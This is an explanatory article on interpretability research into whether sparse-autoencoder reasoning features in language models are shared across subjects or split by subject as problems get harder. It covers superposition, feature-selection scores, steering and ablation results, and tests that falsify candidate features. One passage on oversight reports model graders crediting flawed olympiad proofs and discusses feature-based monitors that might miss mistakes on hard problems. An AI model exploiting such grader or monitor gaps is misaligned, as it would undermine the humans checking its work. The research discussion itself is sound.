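# Do reasoning features in language models stay general or split by subject as problems get harder?

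## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Large language models can now solve hard problems in geometry, number theory, programming and logic. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside these models. Researchers in this field try to break a model's internal state into features, which are components that are active on some inputs and inactive on others. Some features seem to take part in reasoning. Researchers have not settled whether the same reasoning features are used in every subject or each subject has its own, and whether the answer changes as problems get harder.

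In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems and tried twenty of them on university students. One is to find the distance from C to the midpoint of AB in a triangle with AC = 17, BC = 15 and AB = 8. Since 8² + 15² = 17², the triangle has a right angle at B, and Pythagoras's theorem gives √(15² + 4²) = √241. Another is to find the remainder when 2n + 1 is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. Since 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, the remainder is 0.

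The olympiad versions look quite different. *MechGeo* (2026), a paper on proving geometry theorems by computer, reproduces Problem 2 of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this problem, M and N are the midpoints of sides AB and AC of a triangle, K and L are two points inside it that satisfy three equations between angles, and O is the centre of the circle through A, K and L. The task is to prove that O is equally far from M and N. The solver has to find a chain of intermediate facts that are not in the problem statement, rather than compute a number.

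*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reprints a number theory problem from the 2017 Czech-Slovak olympiad: for which nonzero integers k is there an odd number of integer pairs (x, y) with (x² − xy + 2y²)/(x + y) = k? One way to solve it is to multiply out and treat the result as a quadratic in x for each fixed y. Its integer solutions come in pairs, except where the two roots coincide, which happens at y = k and, if 7 divides k, also at y = −k/7. So whether the count is odd or even depends on whether k is a multiple of 7. The solver must also drop the pair (0, 0), which is easy to miss because it solves the multiplied-out equation but makes the original denominator zero. The answer is the nonzero multiples of 7. A solver who forgets to drop (0, 0) gets the integers that are not multiples of 7 instead.

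To solve these four problems, a model might use a separate set of internal parts for each subject, since both number-theory problems depend on divisibility by 7 and both geometry problems involve triangles and midpoints. But the check that saves the last solution isn't specific to number theory. A geometer does much the same thing when asking whether a proof still holds if two points coincide.

Whether a problem is easy or hard depends on the solver. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes one model that completed the whole 2026 IMO, while eighteen runs by weaker models all failed on Problem 3. Researchers measure difficulty by human grading, by the contest the problem came from, or by a named model's pass rate (the share of its sampled attempts that end in a correct answer).

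### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A long solution therefore produces thousands of activations per layer, and everything that follows is based on them.

A neuron is a single unit of the model's own layers. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word only for coordinates that the architecture singles out, for example by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. They found "feature" much harder to define and considered three options: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They preferred the third, though they admitted it was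 slightly circular. In their geometric picture, which is easier to work with, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that token.

Features and neurons in language models mostly don't match one to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

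*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose a single number records "triangle" as +1 and "remainder" as −1. If only one is present, the sign identifies it. If both are present, they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is present. When each feature is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the other, this collision happens on only one token in ten thousand, so the two features can share a dimension with little interference. Three features fit into a plane in the same way, with directions 120 degrees apart, though all three at equal strength again cancel to 0. This depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active. If hard problems activated many more features at once than easy ones do, interference would presumably get worse, making features harder to read on the hard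 problems, which are of most interest here.

But a neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles and rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, raise the possibility that a neuron that responds to both "lender" and "riverside" contexts may simply be responding to the word "bank".

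A neuron that is active on both geometry and number theory problems might represent "midpoint" in one and "remainder" in the other. Counting it as shared would overstate how general the model's reasoning is.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most work on reasoning features therefore uses an added tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of an existing model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list z of feature values, usually far longer than x itself but with most entries at zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. The baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe comes to this, in slightly simplified notation:

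z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Training sets the matrices E and D and the constant vectors a and b. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the full set of learned features is the dictionary. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy, and the second adds up the sizes of the feature values and multiplies the sum by a number λ that the researcher picks. The second term makes it expensive to spread an activation over many features.

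In a small invented example, the activation is x = (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features: "triangle" with direction (1, 0), "remainder" with direction (0, 1), and "checking a step" with direction (0.6, 0.8). Two combinations of these features rebuild x exactly. One uses 3 units of "triangle" and 4 of "remainder", for a penalty of 7λ. The other uses 5 units of "checking a step", for a penalty of 5λ, so it has the lower loss. But the penalty also makes feature values systematically too small. Lowering the 5 to 4.8 adds a squared error of 0.04 and cuts the penalty by 0.2λ, which lowers the total loss whenever λ is above 0.2.

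The Top-K variant removes this distortion. Its encoder computes a score for every feature, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

The decoder is unchanged and the loss is just ‖x − x̂‖². If E holds the same three directions as D and b is zero, the scores in the example are 3, 4 and 5. Setting K = 1 keeps only the 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. Real dictionaries are much bigger. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, and Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million features on GPT-4.

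The toy case also shows that whether a feature looks general or specialised depends partly on the dictionary. If we remove the third direction from the dictionary, the same activation decomposes into a mixture of "triangle" and "remainder", with no general feature. Dictionary size adds a further complication, because larger dictionaries tend to replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.

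### Interventions and training

A feature's activity is weak evidence that the model's output depends on it. For example, a feature may be active whenever a model does algebra because algebra contains equals signs. To test for dependence, researchers intervene on the feature. Ablation removes or replaces its activity. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, multiply the feature's value by (1 − α), so that α = 0.5 halves it and α = 1 ablates it completely. In steering, researchers instead amplify the feature while the model writes and observe how the text changes.

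Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest level, the activation contains some statistical trace of the property. Ablation and steering provide evidence at the fifth level, where intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth requires the explanation to predict the outcomes of changes it was not fitted to. To show that a feature is general, researchers need fifth-level evidence in more than one subject. For example, the feature must be active in both geometry and number theory, and intervening on it must change behaviour in both. A specialised feature is active and has effects in only one subject. Until a feature has passed such tests, it is only a proposed reasoning feature.

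Two kinds of further training can change which features a model has or how it combines them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. Cheng and colleagues examined a model made this way, by fine-tuning a mathematics model on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems itself and is rewarded when an automatic checker accepts its answer. Competition problems with short final answers suit RLVR well. Hendrycks and colleagues had already fixed the format of answers in their collection so that a program could check them.

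### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis, (a), is that the same core of general features does the reasoning in every subject and at every level of difficulty. Other features can still be specific to a subject, since a model that solves a triangle problem must represent somewhere that there is a triangle. One reason to expect a general core is that a single deduction routine reused across subjects uses less of the model's capacity than a separate routine for each.

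Under (b), sharing falls as problems get harder, and the model relies mostly on subject features. Simple problems in any field need a little arithmetic and the ability to follow a definition. Olympiad problems tend to need particular techniques, like the pairing of roots above, which a model might well learn one subject at a time.

The third, (c), is a division of labour. General features steer the process, for instance when a model checks a step or backtracks, while subject features supply the content. The proportion of each may or may not change as problems get harder. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes two features that illustrate the contrast. One is active on symbols and words such as "matrix" and "theta". The other is active on words such as "think", "remember" and "must", but also on common function words. The paper does not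 claim a causal role for either.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for geometry and number theory. Overlap is the number of features two sets share, divided by the number in either set.

| Hypothesis | Overlap as problems get harder | Ablating a reasoning feature found in geometry | Training on hard geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) General core | Stays about level | Harms number theory too, at every difficulty | Improves hard number theory |
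| (b) Split by subject | Falls | Harms easy number theory, barely affects hard | Does little for hard number theory |
| (c) Process and content | May rise, fall or stay level | Harms both subjects if it is a process feature, only geometry if it is a content feature | Helps where number-theory attempts fail for lack of checking or backtracking |

Hypothesis (c) can produce the same change in overlap as either of the others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 process features are active in both subjects and that easy problems add 30 content features per subject. The overlap is 20 out of 80, or 0.25. If hard problems add 120 content features per subject instead of 30 and leave the process features unchanged, the overlap drops to 20 out of 260, or about 0.08. The overlap alone would suggest that reasoning had split by subject, although every process feature is still shared. If hard problems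 instead added many more process features, because they need more checking, the overlap could rise and look like a general core. Telling the hypotheses apart therefore requires sorting features by what they do and running interventions at each level of difficulty.

The answer matters first for transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of problem after training on another. Automatic checkers are easy to build for mathematics with short answers and much harder for, say, legal argument. A developer who trains mainly on problems a checker can grade is relying on the gains to carry over to other problems. Under (a), they probably will. Under (b), this becomes less likely as the target problems get harder. Under (c), it depends on whether the model fails because it checks its work poorly or because it lacks knowledge.

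The other consequence concerns oversight. Researchers can identify a feature most easily on problems whose solutions they can verify line by line, but they would most like to use it on problems where they can't. For example, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that on two of the hardest problems of the 2026 IMO, model-based graders gave credit to proofs that the official graders awarded one point out of seven. A feature that is reliably active when a model skips a necessary check would be a valuable second signal. If the feature is general, a detector calibrated on easy problems has a fair chance of working on hard ones, and steering with the feature might make the model check more. If hard problems call on different features, the detector could miss the same mistake.

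Even a general feature might not be the best tool for monitoring. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance, and that simpler methods have often been better at detecting or steering known ones. Researchers could then use an SAE to find the relevant feature and a simpler detector for the monitoring. That detector would still have to work on hard problems in subjects other than the one they built it on.

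## Finding candidate reasoning features

A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of unlabelled features, most of which have little to do with reasoning, so researchers score every feature automatically and examine only those with the highest scores. The choice of score therefore affects whether reasoning features look general or specialised.

### ReasonScore

Words like "wait" and "perhaps" appear much more often in reasoning models' output than in ordinary worked solutions. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) looked for such words by comparing DeepSeek-R1's attempts with reference solutions to the same problems. They ranked words by the difference in frequency, removed those that are common in books, and picked ten of the rest by hand, none of them specific to one subject: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore",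 "however", "but" and "another".

As a check, they prevented an eight-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on R1's output from writing the ten words, then tested it on the 30 competition problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Accuracy fell from 53.3% to 20.0%, whereas banning ten random words gave 48.6% on average. So the words matter to the model's accuracy, though a model that can't write "wait" may simply have lost its usual way of starting a correction.

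ReasonScore measures how active each feature is around these words. Galichin and colleagues applied it to a dictionary of 65,536 features, using ten million tokens of solutions in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They drew a window around each occurrence of a vocabulary word, from two tokens before it to three after, on the reasoning that a feature involved in a change of direction should be active as the model approaches the word and just after it. The score of a feature is

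score = r × H^0.7 − n

Here r is the feature's average activation inside the windows, divided by the sum of all features' averages there, and n is the same quantity outside the windows. H is an entropy, which measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words. If p₁ to p₁₀ are the proportions of its activity that belong to each word, then

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀) / log 10

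This is 1 for a feature equally active around all ten words and 0 for a feature active around only one.

Two invented features show the effect of the entropy factor. "Doubt" is equally active around all ten words, so H = 1. "Hedging" is active only around "maybe" and "perhaps", and equally so, which gives H = log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.30 and H^0.7 ≈ 0.43. Suppose "doubt" makes up 0.8% of all activity inside the windows and "hedging" 1.0%, while each makes up 0.3% outside. Without the entropy factor, "hedging" would score higher, at 0.7 to 0.5. With it, "doubt" still scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, but "hedging" scores 0.43 − 0.3 = 0.13. A feature that is active only around "wait" has H = 0, so it can't score above zero, however closely its activity follows that word.

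Galichin and colleagues took the top 0.3% of features, about 200, and read examples of text that activated each one. They kept 46, which they interpreted as uncertainty, exploration of alternatives, and reflection on earlier steps. Among other conditions, a feature had to be active on varied reasoning tasks to be kept.

### What the steering gains rest on

To find out what these features do, Galichin and colleagues amplified them one at a time, adding twice the feature's maximum observed value along its direction. For example, when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", the unsteered model spells out the word and counts three. The steered model's output includes several recounts, doubts about the spelling, and the suggestion that the answer might be two, before it also reaches three.

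The reported gains in accuracy are 13.4 percentage points on AIME 2024, 2.2 on MATH-500 (500 problems from the competition collection of Hendrycks and colleagues) and 4 on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). Traces, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, were up to 20.5% longer. No single feature produced all of these gains. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond. The table shows how many percentage points each of four amplified features added, with the change in average trace length in brackets.

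| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4395 | +3.4 (19% longer) | +2.2 (5% longer) | +2.0 (8% longer) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (13% longer) | +1.8 (5% longer) | +4.0 (5% longer) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (14% longer) | +0.8 (21% longer) | +1.0 (14% longer) |
| 61104 | +13.4 (3% shorter) | +1.8 (8% shorter) | +3.0 (5% shorter) |

The whole AIME gain, 20 problems solved instead of 16, comes from feature 61104, which made traces shorter on all three benchmarks. The best results on the other two benchmarks are gains of 11 problems out of 500 and 8 questions out of 198. In the abstract of the conference version, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) give only the 2.2-point gain and the 20.5% longer traces, but these still come from different features. Feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points with traces only 5% longer, while feature 16778 made traces 20.5% longer and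 raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

With 30 problems and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a difference of four problems could easily be luck, especially when it is the best of several results. Galichin and colleagues also measured the MATH-500 gain on the same benchmark they had used to choose features, which favours features that happened to do well there. They had tried all 46 features on it and kept the nine that did best, plus one that shortened answers. It is also unclear how they scored the unsteered model. They describe its scores in the steering test as majority votes over four attempts, but give identical figures as single-attempt scores in the word-ban test. If these are single-attempt scores, some of the apparent gain comes from voting.

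I think several of these features clearly change how the model writes, but the evidence that any of them makes it solve more problems is weak.

### Contrasting reasoning with other text

A more common method is contrastive selection, which compares a feature's activity on reasoning text with its activity on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied it to six models. Their reasoning text was either worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or reasoned answers to questions from many fields, and their other text was general web text. They cut all the text into 64-token pieces and recorded each feature's highest value in each piece. They then computed Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's average peak on reasoning text and on web text, divided by the pooled standard deviation. For example, if a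 feature's peak averages 3.0 on reasoning text and 2.2 on web text, with a pooled standard deviation of 1, then d = 0.8. They kept the 100 features with the largest d, which had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments.

These features separate the two kinds of text, but the texts differ in more than reasoning. Ma and colleagues found that inserting a few words into ordinary text activated many of the selected features. They also amplified the top three features in one model, at the same strength as Galichin and colleagues. AIME accuracy stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% with the other two. All three lowered accuracy on GPQA.

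A narrower contrast is between good and bad reasoning. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* uses solutions that models wrote during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. It treats solutions with rewards of at least 2 as good and those with rewards of at most 0.5 as bad. Each group has 1,000 solutions, with incoherent text removed. Because both groups contain reasoning, words like "wait" are less likely to separate them. But the groups can still differ in whether the solutions are complete, which is the confound in the title.

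None of the scores described so far measures how a feature affects the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares one selection score, a coefficient estimated without intervening on the model, with the effect of steering. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times larger than the effect. In 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, it also had the wrong sign, so amplifying a feature that looked helpful for the answer made the answer less likely.

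*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) therefore tests features' effects as part of the search. For a strategy such as backtracking, it lists typical keywords and estimates how much each feature's direction would raise their logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. This step removes 99% of features with little computation. The method then steers with the remaining features on a small set of problems and keeps the one that best produces the strategy. A feature chosen this way has a demonstrated effect on the model's behaviour, but the keyword filter may have removed others that change the reasoning without making those keywords more likely.

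### Comparing a model with its reasoning version

Researchers can also look for features that appear when a model learns to reason. Galichin and colleagues found almost none of their 46 features in the base model, the version before reasoning training. But comparing two separately trained dictionaries is awkward, because one may split a feature that the other keeps whole. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which can avoid this problem by learning a single dictionary for two models.

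Both models read the same text. For each token, the encoder combines their two activations into one list of feature values, and the decoder rebuilds each model's activation from that list. A feature therefore has one value but two directions, one in each model, and the length of a direction shows how much the feature contributes to that model's activations. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, summarise the two lengths as

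length in reasoning model / (length in base model + length in reasoning model)

Each feature's score is its length in the reasoning model divided by the sum of its lengths in the base and reasoning models. The score is 0.5 for an equally shared feature and close to 1 for a feature that exists almost only in the reasoning model. For example, a feature with length 0.3 in the base model and 0.9 in the reasoning model scores 0.9 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.75.

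Baek and Tegmark trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on three Qwen models and their distilled versions, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Most features were shared between the original and distilled models. The features most specific to the smallest reasoning model included one for self-reflection and one for checking a computation. Baek and Tegmark's examples of the self-reflection feature come from a geometry problem about a triangle's altitudes and from a programming problem. Their examples of the checking feature come from running a program on a test case and from expanding an algebraic expression. We'd expect this of general features, but two examples of each are too few to show how evenly a feature is active across subjects.

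In an ablation test, Baek and Tegmark removed features that were often active on words such as "wait", "therefore" and "alternatively" and had longer directions in the reasoning model than in the base model. The logits of those words fell in the reasoning model and barely changed in the base model. Some of that difference comes from how the features were chosen, since removing a feature takes more out of the model in which its direction is longer. In steering tests, amplifying one feature made a distilled model repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5 − 1?", and amplifying another made it answer a question about a number sequence with hardly any checking.

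Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features present in only one of the two models tend to be active on more tokens and have more mixed meanings than other features. The crosscoder features that look most specific to reasoning training may therefore be among the hardest to interpret.

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for features that affect the probability of the word "wait". They trained a crosscoder on the distilled Llama that Galichin and colleagues studied, together with its base model. They then estimated how setting each feature to zero on the token just before the word would change its probability, and kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. Many of the features that raised it did little more than produce the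 word, and amplifying them often gave strings of "wait wait wait". Amplifying features that lowered it had more varied effects. When the model was looking for three primes that add up to 100, it returned to its first approach, expressed uncertainty or brought up irrelevant facts.

Troitskii and colleagues steered a model with four of these features on 100 MATH-500 problems. The model solved 81 without steering, and 79, 81 and 84 when steered with three of the features. With the fourth, which promotes "wait", it solved 61, although its traces were 45% longer. So steering with a feature can make a model write more of what looks like reflection while solving fewer problems.

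The timing of steering also affects the result. Troitskii and colleagues amplified features only during the first 100 tokens, because steering throughout made the text worse. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering the full R1 model from the first token failed, and that steering worked only after the model had written its usual opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". A failed steering test may therefore mean that the researchers intervened at the wrong point.

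### Sorting sentences and the hybrid model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, found candidate features by grouping sentences, without a word list or a contrast. They collected 430,122 sentences that reasoning models wrote while answering exam questions in many subjects, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They trained Top-K SAEs on these averages, with three active features per sentence and only 5 to 50 features in the dictionary. An SAE this small essentially sorts sentences into groups. A language model read examples from each group and named it, with names such as "Verifying Intermediate Steps", "Planning Next Steps" or "Recalling Mathematical Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues judged that 10 to 20 groups described the reasoning fairly well, but they used language models as graders and had not checked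 these graders against human ones.

One token rarely shows whether a reasoning step is correct, so it makes sense to work with whole steps. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also computes features for whole steps. A small classifier used these features to predict whether a step was correct, and it was at least 10% more accurate than always guessing the more common answer.

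Venhoff and colleagues then asked whether a base model can already carry out these kinds of step. In their hybrid model, the base model writes the solution with its weights unchanged, while a reasoning model processes the same text. The reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step should come next, and the hybrid adds a steering vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations. Venhoff and colleagues trained each of these vectors separately, instead of using the SAE's own directions, to make the base model more likely to write sentences containing that kind of step. They also trained one general vector on random samples of reasoning text. At each steered token, the hybrid tries several steering strengths and keeps the result to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability, so the reasoning model has some influence over the wording as well as the timing.

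The best result came from the base model Qwen2.5-32B paired with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with RLVR. On MATH-500, the base model solved 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and QwQ 86.4%. The hybrid recovered 21 of the 23 points between the base model and QwQ, or 91%, while steering 12% of tokens. Other pairs did worse on the same problems. Two pairs of 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered about 60% and 57% of the gap, one of 1.5 billion recovered 18%, and Llama-3.1-8B recovered 3.5%, or 1.8 points out of 52. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, recovery ranged from 0% to 82%, but the 82% was only 1.8 points out of 2.2. The baseline score also differed between pairings, with Qwen2.5-32B solving 59.4% of MATH-500 in one and 63.4% in the other.

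Most of the gain in the best pair didn't depend on identifying the right kind of step. The general vector alone raised accuracy to 76.8%, which accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points. Adding the other vectors at random gave 77.8%, and replacing those vectors with random directions gave 77.2%. Adding the right vectors at the right moments gave 84.4%. Venhoff and colleagues describe the general vector as mostly stylistic, but they also found that it made the base model restate problems and verify intermediate results, which could well help it get more answers right.

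The experiment gives some support to hypothesis (c), a division of labour between process and content. Venhoff and colleagues derived the vectors from exam answers on subjects including law, biology and physics, yet steering with them improved performance on competition mathematics. The category "Planning Next Steps" accounted for a fifth of the steered tokens on MATH-500 but was not among the three most common categories on GSM8K. However, these categories are too broad to show whether planning in geometry and planning in number theory use the same features.

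### How the selection method can decide the answer

These methods are not neutral between general and specialised features. Suppose there are ten subjects and two features. The general one reaches a value of 4 in half of the reasoning texts in every subject. The other reaches 4 in half of the geometry texts and is inactive elsewhere. Neither is ever active on web text. Cohen's d then depends heavily on what a researcher compares:

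| Texts compared | d of general feature | d of geometry feature |
|---|---|---|
| All ten subjects, equally mixed, with web text | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| Geometry with web text | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Geometry with the other nine subjects | 0 | 1.41 |

The two features are equally strong within geometry. In the first comparison, the geometry feature would probably not make a top-100 list like that of Ma and colleagues. In the third comparison, the general feature disappears. A researcher using the same model and dictionary could report that reasoning features are general or specialised, depending on the comparison.

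ReasonScore favours general features because the words it uses are common to every subject and it averages over a mixed collection of solutions. If geometry made up a twentieth of that collection, a feature confined to geometry would score a twentieth of what an equally strong general feature scores. The manual check for activity on varied tasks adds to this bias. The sentence groups of Venhoff and colleagues have a similar bias, since a dictionary of 15 features covering law, biology and physics is too small to include a feature about angles between chords. These studies found mostly general features, but given these biases, that is weak evidence for a general core.

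The dictionary's training data can have the same effect before any features are selected. Goodfire trained one SAE for R1 on a broad set of reasoning problems and another on mathematics alone. A dictionary trained only on mathematics can use more of its features for distinctions within mathematics, so it may contain separate features for geometry and number theory where a broader dictionary has one feature for both.

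Problem difficulty can also bias which features are selected. In Galichin and colleagues' tests, the unsteered model averaged 12,400 tokens per AIME problem and 3,900 per MATH-500 problem. A score that averages over tokens would give an AIME solution about three times the weight of a MATH-500 solution, so features that matter mainly on easier problems would tend to rank lower.

A fairer search would use one dictionary trained on balanced data, select features separately for each subject and level of difficulty, and then compare the lists. General features would appear in several lists, and specialised ones in only one. But a feature that responds to the word "wait" could also appear in every list, because solutions in every subject contain that word.

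## Ruling out wording, topic and dictionary size

A feature for "wait" can look general, and a feature that is active on "≡", the symbol number theorists use for equal remainders, can look specialised, even if neither plays any part in how the model solves problems. The dictionary can also make features look more general or more specialised than they are, because its size, training data and random starting values affect whether one general feature shows up as one feature or several.

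### Why sparsity favours fixed cues

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, an earlier version of their study of contrastive selection, gave a mathematical reason to expect features that follow wording. They treat the activation on a piece of reasoning as a sum of two parts:

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is a single direction for a cue that recurs in reasoning text, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and how the solver breaks up the problem. It has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over m other directions, and b sets its strength. The dictionary contains all of these directions, so without a sparsity penalty it would rebuild h exactly.

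With the penalty λ‖z‖₁, the best code shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, whatever m is. If the varied part spreads over four directions, its components are typically around 0.5, so most exceed the cut-off and about half of its squared length remains. Over 100 directions, its components are typically around 0.1, so fewer than one in twenty exceed the cut-off and about 1% of the squared length remains. Ma and colleagues proved a similar result for Top-K dictionaries.

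This argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If a model used the same direction whenever it checked a step, regardless of wording, that direction would behave like the cue and the dictionary would keep it. The mathematics therefore shows what an SAE would lose if reasoning were spread out, but not whether it is. Ma and colleagues use the argument only to motivate their experiments.

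### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text. It must stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning. It must stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic. Contrastive selection checks only the first condition.

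To check the second, they found the tokens and short sequences on which each selected feature was most active. They inserted a few of these into 64-token pieces of ordinary web text, for example by putting three tokens at the start or replacing random words with them. They tried eight ways of inserting them, with 500 texts per condition, and classified each feature by the largest rise in its activity. A rise counted as large if Cohen's d was at least 0.8 and negligible if it was below 0.2.

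The test covered 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and selection score. The table pools the 20 that used Cohen's d as the selection score. Its last column gives the number of features that did not respond to the inserted tokens and went on to a further test.

| Model | Large rise | At least a small rise | Features tested further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 67% | 117 |
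| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 83% | 91 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 36% | 68% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 75% | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 44% | 40 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 50% | 40 |

In the abstract, the share of features that a few tokens can trigger is 45% to 90%. This range is for the 14 main configurations, which cover the first three models. Across all 22 configurations, the range is 43% to 96%. The share would be lower if small effects were not counted. In the Gemma 2 models, hardly any features showed a large rise.

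Even a large rise in d can leave a feature less active than it is on real reasoning. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, Ma and colleagues report that inserting tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text. The inserted tokens seem to have produced some very strong activations without reproducing the pattern of activation usual on reasoning text.

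### Counterexamples written by a language model

The features that did not respond to the inserted tokens might have been tracking something deeper than individual tokens. Ma and colleagues sampled up to 20 of these features per configuration and used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Gemini proposed an explanation of what each feature detects, based on the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it. It then wrote passages that fitted the explanation but contained no reasoning, and also paraphrased the original reasoning texts.

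A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if it raised the feature's activation above half its highest value on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted against it if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini wrote five passages and five paraphrases per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early once three of each had counted against the feature. It then classified the feature using all the results.

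None of the 248 features from the main configurations was classified as genuine. The same was true of the 117 features from the other three models and the nine left over when Ma and colleagues selected features by two other scores.

One of the features that failed was active on a solution that divides 17 candies between two children, written with phrases like "I should consider" and "I need to". It was also active on instructions for assembling a bookshelf in the same style. When Gemini rewrote the candy solution impersonally, keeping the division and the remainder of 1, the feature was nearly inactive, so it evidently depends on the first-person phrasing.

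Other counterexamples are less convincing. In the bookshelf text, which counts as free of reasoning, the writer works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for drilled holes. This is simple planning, so a general planning feature should be active on it. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One original multiplies 63 by 400 by multiplying by 4 and then by 100, but its paraphrase contains only the general point that powers of ten make large multiplications easier. A feature for breaking a calculation into steps should be inactive on that paraphrase.

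The study also has no positive control, such as running the same procedure on a feature with a well-established meaning. Gemini had up to 50 attempts to find three counterexamples of each kind, so perhaps few features of any kind would survive. The result is strong evidence that these features are not pure detectors of reasoning, but weaker evidence that they have nothing to do with it.

### Cue features can still have effects

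Features that fail these conditions can still affect what a model does. Cheng and colleagues suppressed the three features with the largest total activity in their reasoning model. One of them, which they call a reasoning monitor, is active in contexts such as "Maybe this approach isn't working". Suppressing the features badly damaged the model's ability to produce formal output, and in one case the variety of its vocabulary fell by 63% as the text became repetitive. They concluded that the same features contribute to both reasoning and formatting. A model that can no longer write in the right format would also get more answers wrong, so the experiment shows that the features affect the model's output but doesn't establish what they do.

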